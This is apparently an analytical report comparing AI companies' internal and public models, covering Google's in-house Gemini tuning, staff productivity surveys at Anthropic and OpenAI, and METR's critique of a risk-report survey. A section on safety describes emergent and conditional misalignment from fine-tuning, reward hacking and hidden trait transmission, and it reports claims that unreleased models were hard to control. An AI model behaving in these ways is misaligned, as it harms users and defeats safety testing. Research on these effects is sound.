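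This figure assumes that the October Carbon and the November Carbon were the same model. Google's internal code names do not always match its public names. For example, it released Barium-B as Argon. In October, Business Insider could not tell whether Carbon would be an update to Argon or a separate product. The public name makes a match likely, but Google may well have trained the model further before release.

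Once Carbon was announced, outsiders could check the leaked opinion of it. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 points on its overall index, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for Argon. The employee's impression was about right, although the index covers much more than coding. The tests also found weaknesses that the leaked messages hadn't mentioned. Carbon gave false answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge and trailed several rivals on professional tasks.

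Google later confirmed that staff had used Carbon before release. The company said in its announcement that internal teams had seen the model "run for days", and the head of Antigravity, a Google coding tool, wrote that colleagues had enjoyed using it on their hardest tasks. Both remarks were promotional. A run of several days may also depend on a large computing budget, so it doesn't show that staff had a better model than customers would get.

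Carbon also makes it less clear how much Google relies on specialised models. Six months after The Information reported that Google was relying more on models trained on its own code, some Google staff were enthusiastic about trying Carbon, a version of the general model, in Jetski, their internal coding tool. The general model may have become good enough to replace the tuned ones, or Google may have used both for different work. Google may also have tuned the copy of Carbon it put into Jetski. The leaked messages are consistent with all three explanations.

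Google's quick release of Carbon fits the argument that developers need to sell a model before rivals catch up. Carbon was only a point ahead of its nearest rival, and Google made it generally available 13 days after announcing it, the same interval as for Argon.

### Results credited to unreleased models

Some unreleased models are known mainly for what they have produced. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one containing only zero. The proof shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

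Anthropic credited the result to an internal Claude research model and said its researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checkable version of the proof, and three independent checking programs accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have settled nothing new.

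The proof is therefore correct, but checking it does not show which model found it. Only Anthropic can confirm that, and the phrase "research model" could mean either a model trained specially for research, which would be specialisation, or a general model still in development, which would be early access. The result may also reflect a difference in computing power per task, since a proof checker can pick out one success among many attempts. Without knowing how many attempts Anthropic's model made, nobody can say whether a public model could have found the same proof with the same computing power.

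The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November raises the same difficulty. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) covered the result, which a mathematician at Anthropic obtained with Claude's help. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, adds that the mathematician used an unreleased "research" version. Because a human expert also contributed, the result is even harder to attribute to the difference between two versions of a model.

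### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

The same Axios report, published on November 24, makes the broadest claim about unreleased models. According to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies have models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Researchers had reportedly found the models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

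Mills does not name the sources or give test scores, so it is hard to know what "far more powerful" means. Employees worried about a model also have a reason to emphasise its abilities. But two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, and in the statements Axios published, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

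The mathematical results support the claim for mathematics, but they cannot show how large the gap is for ordinary programming or AI research. METR's direct comparison of in-house and public models is more informative about that.

Axios' sources mainly described early access to general models. They did not claim that the companies had tuned these models to their own code. People inside both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One option was to sell outsiders products for business, science and mathematics without giving them the underlying model.

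## Measured effects of training a model on a company's own work

Google has published unusually detailed measurements of how specialisation changes a model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google (GfG), a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens from its own engineering work. The paper compares GfG with ordinary Gemini on benchmarks and in an experiment with 29,000 developers.

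The project grew out of older ones. By June 2024, a few months after news of Goose, Google had tuned smaller coding tools on logs of its engineers' work. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) announced in *AI in software engineering at Google* that the company would combine the same kind of data with Gemini.

### What GfG learned from

Google's engineers work in a single repository of billions of lines of code, which depends on internal libraries, storage systems and tools that are absent from public training data. GfG's training data includes that code and much of the work around it: code reviews, bug reports and their fixes, design documents, an internal question-and-answer site, performance logs, and timelines of what engineers searched for and opened as they worked. Kini and colleagues give an illustrative data mix in which plain code makes up only a quarter of the total.

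A code review becomes a training example made up of the original code, the reviewer's comment and the corrected code. Google's code editor also saves snapshots while an engineer works. If a program fails to build at snapshot 2 and builds at snapshot 5, the edits in between contain the fix. Google extracted millions of examples this way without labelling them by hand.

For editing tasks, the model learns to predict a code change from the old code and an instruction, such as a reviewer's comment or an error message. Training scores the model only on the changed tokens, so it learns to write the correction rather than the faulty code.

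### Forgetting of general skills

Google first took a Gemini model that had finished pretraining and continued pretraining it on internal data. The resulting model was good at maintaining Google's code but had lost much of its general ability, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Google then mixed some of Gemini's original pretraining data back in and started from an earlier snapshot of Gemini, taken before the last phase of pretraining. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved at the first attempt.

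| Version | Data science | Code from plain-language requests | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| GfG, first method | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| GfG, revised method | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

The revised method prevented most of the damage, but GfG still solved 15% fewer data science problems and 28% fewer competitive programming problems than Gemini. The results do not show how much each of the two changes helped.

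Forgetting also affected much smaller models at Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. In *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models on 120,000 of the company's C++ files. The models' average score on HumanEval, a public test of writing short programs, fell from about 45% to 34%. Their ability to translate between programming languages hardly changed.

After the internal training, Google put GfG through Gemini's usual post-training, with extra examples from staff tools. Google also had to customise the model's routing. Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the network's many parts. Google's data was so uniform that the router overloaded some parts, and scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through training. A set of artificial examples meant to improve the model's reasoning also made it worse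 at calling tools. A company that retunes a model whenever a new base model appears may have to check for problems like these each time.

### What a public benchmark would show

Kini and colleagues compared GfG with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the equivalent general model, and published the ratios of the two models' scores. The table converts the main ratios to percentages and adds two results from daily use.

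| Measure | GfG compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Where Google measured it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in public software) | +5% | Public benchmark |
| Aider, search-and-replace edits | +13% | Public benchmark |
| Aider, edits in unified diff format | −6% | Public benchmark |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | −16% | Public benchmark |
| Google software engineering tasks | +5% | Internal benchmark |
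| Google code transformations | +4% | Internal benchmark |
| Iterations per turn | −23% | Daily use |
| Survival of accepted code | +17% | Daily use |

On public tests, GfG is slightly better at fixing software and clearly worse at expert-level questions. Kini and colleagues call the drop on expert-level questions marginal, but it is larger than GfG's gain on any coding benchmark in the table. The training data may explain the 13% gain on Aider, because a code review ties each comment to a specific block of code, much as a search-and-replace edit ties each change to one.

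GfG's advantage on Google's internal benchmarks is about as large as its advantage on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public projects. The training therefore probably taught some general skill at software maintenance, not just facts about Google. This supports the argument for one model for everyone, since Google could in principle teach the public Gemini the same skill. The gain is small, though. If Gemini solved 60% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, GfG would solve 63%, or 15 more, and some of that difference could be chance.

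Neither kind of benchmark is a good guide to results in daily use. Chandra and Tabachnyk had already found that offline scores are often only rough proxies for a tool's value to its users.

### The experiment with 29,000 developers

In September 2025 Google randomly gave some developers GfG and others ordinary Gemini for seven working days, without telling them which they had. The developers mostly used a coding agent that plans a task, edits several files and corrects itself using test results. Because the two groups used the same tools with different models, the experiment isolates the effect of training much better than news reports about in-house models can.

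GfG took 23.1% fewer iterations per turn, but the average turn finished only 8.9% sooner. Iterations must therefore have taken about 18% longer on average (0.911 ÷ 0.769 ≈ 1.18), so developers saved less time than the fall in iterations suggests.

The quality of the code also improved. With GfG, the share of lines that developers accepted was 4.5% higher, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 16.8% higher. Together, these figures imply that the share of the model's code that ended up in submissions was about 22% higher (1.045 × 1.168 ≈ 1.22). Developers with GfG also submitted 11–14% more changes that used the agent, but they may not have submitted more changes overall, because people may use a better agent more often.

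None of these figures can be used directly in a break-even calculation for a model like Birch, because that calculation depends on how much staff time tuning saves. The 8.9% is a reduction in the time each turn took, and developers spend much of their day on other things.

Earlier use of GfG may also have skewed the experiment. Some developers in the control group complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for workarounds to get GfG back, so they had evidently used it before the experiment began. They may have been writing prompts that suited GfG, which would make ordinary Gemini look worse. Any who regained access to GfG, however, would have made the measured difference smaller.

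Kini and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro because their internal benchmark data was most complete for it, although Gemini 3 had come out by the time the paper appeared. Their results show that GfG beat the general model of its own generation, but they don't show whether it would have beaten Gemini 3.

### The migration that took half the time

Google's advertising division had to convert many identification numbers from 32-bit to 64-bit integers, because a 32-bit integer cannot go above about 2.1 billion. Kini and colleagues report that GfG cut the total time by an estimated 50% compared with manual methods.

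*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months, using a version of Gemini that Google had fine-tuned on its internal code. The model wrote 69% of the edits, measured in characters. The developers estimated that the system halved the time they needed compared with earlier manual migrations.

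The model was only one part of that system. Every night, a program used Google's index of its code to find the places that referred to a given number, directly or through a chain of up to five steps. Other programs sorted these places by whether they needed changing. The model edited the files, and automated checks threw out any edit that broke the build or failed a test. The developers then reviewed the remaining edits. In an earlier migration, which took about two years, developers found the references with text searches and changed every one by hand.

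The 50% therefore measures the benefit of a tuned model and a great deal of new software over manual work, not the benefit of GfG over ordinary Gemini. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate what each component contributed. They also had no precise records of time spent, and the three developers had given feedback on the system while Google was building it.

Another migration had a larger estimated time saving and required little private knowledge. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a switch from Joda to java.time, two public Java libraries for dates and times. Technical leads estimated that AI saved about 89% of the time on small groups of changes. Gemini's training data covered both libraries well enough that engineers didn't need to explain them. The model did need one piece of internal code, a set of conversion functions, which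 the engineers supplied along with the files.

### Could documents or better tools do the same?

In the 29,000-developer experiment, ordinary Gemini needed significantly more turns than GfG to get Google's internal build rules and imports right. A harness could look up facts like these and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Kini and colleagues left a comparison with retrieval outside the scope of their work. Researchers at Tencent and IBM did compare training with retrieval, and reached opposite conclusions.

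Wang and colleagues gave Tencent's models 20 lines of internal code and asked for the next line. Averaged over the six models, the share of answers that matched exactly was:

- 24.8% with no adaptation
- 44.2% after fine-tuning
- 53.8% with similar code retrieved from the company's files
- 57.4% with both

Fine-tuning added 19.4 percentage points on its own but only 3.7 when retrieval already supplied the model with similar code. Retrieval kept improving as the collection of files grew, while fine-tuning gained almost nothing beyond 90,000 files.

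A fine-tuned model runs faster than one that relies on retrieved code, because its prompts need no extra text. Adding five pieces of retrieved code made the prompts about ten times as long and cut the models' output per second by 78%. Kini and colleagues give a similar reason for using GfG in Smart Paste, a feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings and has to respond within milliseconds.

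Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better than retrieval in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on two private codebases and counted the single-character edits needed to correct each answer. For function calls in the larger codebase, the best-matching opening of one model's answer needed 84 edits with no adaptation, 82 with retrieval and 42 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also taught the models when to stop, whereas without it they generated thousands of unwanted characters, even with retrieval.

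The search method may explain part of the disagreement. At Tencent, a keyword search gave the 53.8% result, while a search using the neural model CodeBERT did no better than using no retrieved code. At IBM, Finkler and colleagues searched with a general-purpose model for comparing sentences. A keyword search might have made retrieval look better there too, though it probably would not have taught the models to stop.

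Retrieval seems to be the safer choice for questions about company documents. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) found that retrieval was the most expensive method to run on car industry data but the cheapest per correct answer, because it saved so much human work.

The rest of the harness can also matter more than training. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on coding tasks using four harnesses. Two versions of the training raised the share of tasks solved by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points, gains too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The average gap between the best and worst harness was 7.13 points. The study used only one weak model, which solved fewer than one task in ten, and the tasks came from public software. *Building an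 Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the Brazilian technology company, better tools and safeguards improved the agent's reliability more than rewording its prompts did. One useful change let the agent replace a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file.

These studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect at Google. Tencent's training set had 401 million tokens, about 1/2,500 of GfG's, and most of the tests measured short completions by small models. The studies do suggest that the easiest part of GfG's advantage to reproduce without training would be its knowledge of details such as build rules and internal function definitions, because a harness can supply these when the model needs them. Lessons a model might learn from millions of reviewed corrections are harder to fit into a prompt.

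### Do the base model's safety results still hold?

Kini and colleagues report no safety tests of GfG, and ordinary Gemini's safety test results may not carry over to it. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and no warning. They discovered in 2025 that the tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

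The headline rate depended heavily on which questions were asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that two controls in the original study, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, did not produce the effect. The harm seemed to depend on examples in which an assistant gave people flawed code without telling them about the flaws, since fine-tuning on code alone did not cause it.

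Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples, and compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentence openings. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

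The effect was reproduced in GPT-4o but appeared consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. These runs lasted about 40 steps, so it is unclear where a company would have to stop in a run of a trillion tokens.

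Ordinary company code differs from this training data in ways that should reduce the risk. Engineers mostly mean their code to work, and reviewers reject some of the code that doesn't. Google also scored GfG on corrections and not on the faults before them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 sets of harmful training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no emergent misalignment. GfG also went through Gemini's post-training after learning from Google's code, whereas researchers in the original experiment fine-tuned a finished model and tested it straight away.

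Dubiński and colleagues give reasons not to rely too much on mixing or later training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the mix, standard questions produced almost no misaligned answers. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment under that instruction. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations could also leave a model that passed standard tests but misbehaved on code-like prompts, as could training on the supposedly safe educational examples, at least in GPT-4.1.

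This result is a concern for in-house models because staff use them mainly for code. If training on company data made a model misaligned only when a prompt resembled that data, standard chat questions would not reveal the problem, but engineers could encounter it every day.

A second experiment by Dubiński and colleagues resembles company data more closely, since nearly all of its examples looked alike and only one category was bad. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when asked about boredom on a road trip. The corporate equivalent might be one old project full of careless code. However, the recipes were deliberately poisonous, and nobody has shown that honest mistakes have the same effect.

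Reinforcement learning on a company's own tasks may be riskier than training on its old code. Earlier studies that Schreiber and Goldstein review found emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). If a company turns its past code changes into graded exercises with weak tests, a model has many chances to learn reward hacking.

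Training on AI-written code may also cause problems. Kini and colleagues report that AI writes more than 75% of the code at Google, including drafts, but their paper covers only data from human engineers. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. If code can carry traits in the same way, reviewing it for bugs would not remove them.

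Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards without making a model malicious. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small amounts of benign training data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A staff-only model weakened in this way could help an employee, or someone using a stolen account, with a request that the public version would refuse.

A company therefore needs to test the tuned model itself, including on prompts that resemble its staff's real work. It also needs to distinguish misalignment from lost ability. Domingues and colleagues measured general capability alongside misalignment for this reason. GfG shows why this is necessary, since a model that scores 16% lower on expert questions may give wrong medical advice more often simply because it has lost knowledge.

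### Software maintenance and AI research

The results for GfG cover software engineering across Google, especially changes to existing code. AI researchers do some of the same work, such as repairing a training program that won't build, and GfG would probably help with that. Kini and colleagues do not report separate results for AI researchers, and even a large effect on this group, good or bad, might not be visible in an average over 29,000 developers.

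The measures are also a poor fit for research, where an experiment can fail even if every line of its code survives review, and a researcher may discard good code because the idea behind it was wrong. Seven days is too short to see whether a team chose better experiments or finished a new model sooner. As the paper describes it, GfG's training data includes design documents and bug fixes but no collection of research results or failed experiments. Of the paper's tests, the data science problems are probably the closest to analysing an experiment, and GfG did worse on them than ordinary Gemini.

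GfG might still help AI research by freeing computing power, which some think limits progress more than researchers' time does. Google used the model in ECO, a system that finds and rewrites inefficient code. According to Kini and colleagues, ECO made more than 6,400 changes and saves the equivalent of about 500,000 processor cores per quarter. But those are general-purpose processors, and training a large AI model depends mainly on specialised chips.

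## Companies' own figures and surveys of their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on AI research itself, for which Google's paper on GfG has no separate results. The figures come from company records and employees' estimates. Most compare recent work with earlier work or with work done without AI, and very few compare an in-house model with a public one.

### OpenAI's results by task

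OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over the same period, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

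*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model to answer requests. Developers rarely publish how well the AI they use in-house does different kinds of work, and an average would hide the threefold difference here.

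The doubling since March may overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed. Suppose monitoring made up 30% of the tasks in March and 60% in October, and the rest were inference coding. If the agents' success rates had stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on inference coding, their overall rate would still have risen from 41% to 57%. The real mix was more varied, but it may have shifted in this direction. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report by the company, noted that agents' work on monitoring had grown markedly between January and August.

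According to that September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. If 32 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. OpenAI called its methods preliminary and may have changed them by November.

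In the six months before the September report, staff also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The 46% for October is stricter because it counts only unaided work, but it is a share of the tasks that researchers delegated, and they delegated very little high-level planning.

### Spending, and the question of which models

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, about four times the figure for mid-August. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000. OpenAI presumably pays less because it runs the models itself, but an outside laboratory would have to pay roughly the full price for the same amount of use. Even if both used identical weights, OpenAI's staff would have a much bigger computing budget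 per person.

The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (nearly 46 hours) per researcher per day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. Long running times do not mean good results, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. A respondent who is indifferent to that trade thinks six people with the agents do as much as ten without them, or that the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10 ÷ 6). This assumes that the team would lose those people for the same three months and that all its members are equally productive. The answer also depends on what respondents imagined using instead, such as older agents or no AI at all.

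OpenAI's September report does not identify the models behind its agents or mention any training on the company's own code. The Rundown AI also attributes the November results to agents in general rather than to a particular model. Staff may have used public models, early versions of products, models tuned for OpenAI's research, or a mixture that changed between March and October. The low score on inference coding is not evidence against tuning, because an untuned model might have done worse on the same tasks.

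Some of the difference between staff and customers comes from how they use AI rather than from the model. OpenAI also sells its coding tool, Codex, to outsiders, and *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, compares how the two groups use it. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while outside organisations adopted it more slowly and less consistently. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Practice with the tool could make staff look as if they had a better model.

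### Anthropic's records of its own work

Anthropic is more specific about its models. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* gave results for named versions of Claude, including results for Mythos Preview from the weeks when only staff had it. All are general models, and Anthropic does not mention one tuned on the company's own code.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

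Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may be well worth having, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because the company would probably have left the errors alone.

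Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a programming session without correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate was 76% in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and engineers may bring Claude different problems from month to month, so this measure has much the same weaknesses as OpenAI's.

A fixed test avoids the second weakness. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training. The comparison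 between models is still sound, but the two models are eleven months apart, and most of the difference is probably ordinary progress between generations.

A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real sessions, from January to March 2026, when a colleague had made a wrong choice. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session had ended then compared each model's suggestion with the person's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

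These figures overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic picked moments when the person chose badly. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Anthropic's general models are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Specialised models should show the same pattern, so outsiders cannot use this pattern to tell whether a company has specialised its models.

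Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed an index of how much AI research is done by AI. By this index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, workplace messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached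 full autonomy, but more than 90% involved at least collaboration between AI and people.

The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, so large numbers of trivial tasks cannot dominate it. It still measures who does the work, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude led a quarter of all tasks but took as long as a person on each, the index would be 25% and research would be no faster, although staff would have time for other things.

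### The survey of 16 people

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. For its February 2026 risk report, which assesses how much danger its current models pose, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

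The system card for Opus 4.6 reports 16 employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity. The median gain was 100%, which means doing twice as much, and the mean was 152%. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, the latter an eightfold increase. If only one person answered 700%, that answer raised the mean from about 115% to 152%.

The risk report depended on a different question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR examined the survey in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found several faults:

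- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero had to give the same answer.
- The survey's introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. The table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates.
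- Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers implied less risk.
- Sixteen is a small number of respondents. Six months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for a study of how AI was changing their work.

Anthropic also miscounted an answer when it reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing.

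Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It told METR that the remaining respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations. METR expected the company to correct the count. It considered the miscount a significant issue, but the small sample and selective follow-up minor ones.

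METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion about danger. AI might take over all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. This partial automation could speed up progress enough to cause the same risks as full automation.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Both kinds of evidence required people outside the company to have access to the model, so outsiders might have only the survey for a staff-only model like Birch.

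### The fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, then still an in-house model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic told them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work like the 800 fixes.

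The larger sample makes this poll less vulnerable to a single extreme answer, but it does not make the respondents better at judging their own speed. METR has good evidence that people judge it badly. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR let 16 experienced programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% does not indicate how AI affects speed today. The trial is still relevant because the programmers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped.

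Anthropic cites METR's research and accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. It adds that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant. It still finds the general result plausible because its other records also point to large gains. However, several of those records, such as lines of code, are also biased upward.

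The fourfold estimate compares Mythos Preview with having no AI, so even if accurate, it does not measure the gap between in-house and public models. Anthropic's staff and customers could both already use Opus 4.6. If that model doubled a researcher's output, as the median answer in the earlier survey suggests, and Mythos Preview quadrupled it, staff had a twofold advantage over customers. That advantage would come from early access rather than tuning. The twofold figure is very rough because it combines two surveys with different respondents and possibly different questions, and because in March nobody had used Mythos Preview for more than five weeks.

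### Why a fivefold speedup can do so little

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends four weeks writing and debugging code, four waiting for training runs, and two choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. If an AI system makes the coding five times as fast, the coding takes 0.8 weeks and the rest still takes six. The project then takes 6.8 weeks, which is 1.47 times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

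This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same,

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work that becomes five times as fast | Speedup of the whole job | Speedup if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.78 times | 5 times |
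| 95% | 4.17 times | 20 times |

The slow parts can also take longer. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing more code. If the researcher in the example needs an extra week to check the AI's work, the project takes 7.8 weeks and the speedup falls to 1.28 times.

On the other hand, the researcher could start a second project while the first one's training runs are under way. Each project used to take six weeks of the researcher's time and now takes 2.8, so with enough chips the researcher could complete 2.1 times as many. If the company's chips were already fully occupied, it could not run more experiments of the same size, however quickly staff wrote the code. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing had also grown a great deal, so agents may not be the only cause.

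Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. By the formula from *AI 2027*, if a fivefold gain in coding made all algorithmic research 1.47 times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, applies this kind of reasoning to the Mythos Preview poll, arguing that a company does not progress four times as fast when each of its researchers is four times as productive. Respondents may have allowed for the slow parts of their own jobs, but the company's progress also depends on chips and reviewers that they share with colleagues.

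Anthropic largely accepts this. It cites Amdahl's law itself, and it estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That estimate is compatible with the poll, because if AI makes part of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speedup stays below two as long as that part originally took less than two thirds of the time.

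In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that AI can matter a lot before it can choose research directions well, contrary to what some people conclude. It says that most progress comes from enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If staff only have to supply the direction, each can steer far more work, and the gains can compound even if Claude never develops good research judgement. The argument is persuasive for work that needs many small experiments. It is weaker for large training runs, which are limited by the supply of chips, and Anthropic acknowledges that a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

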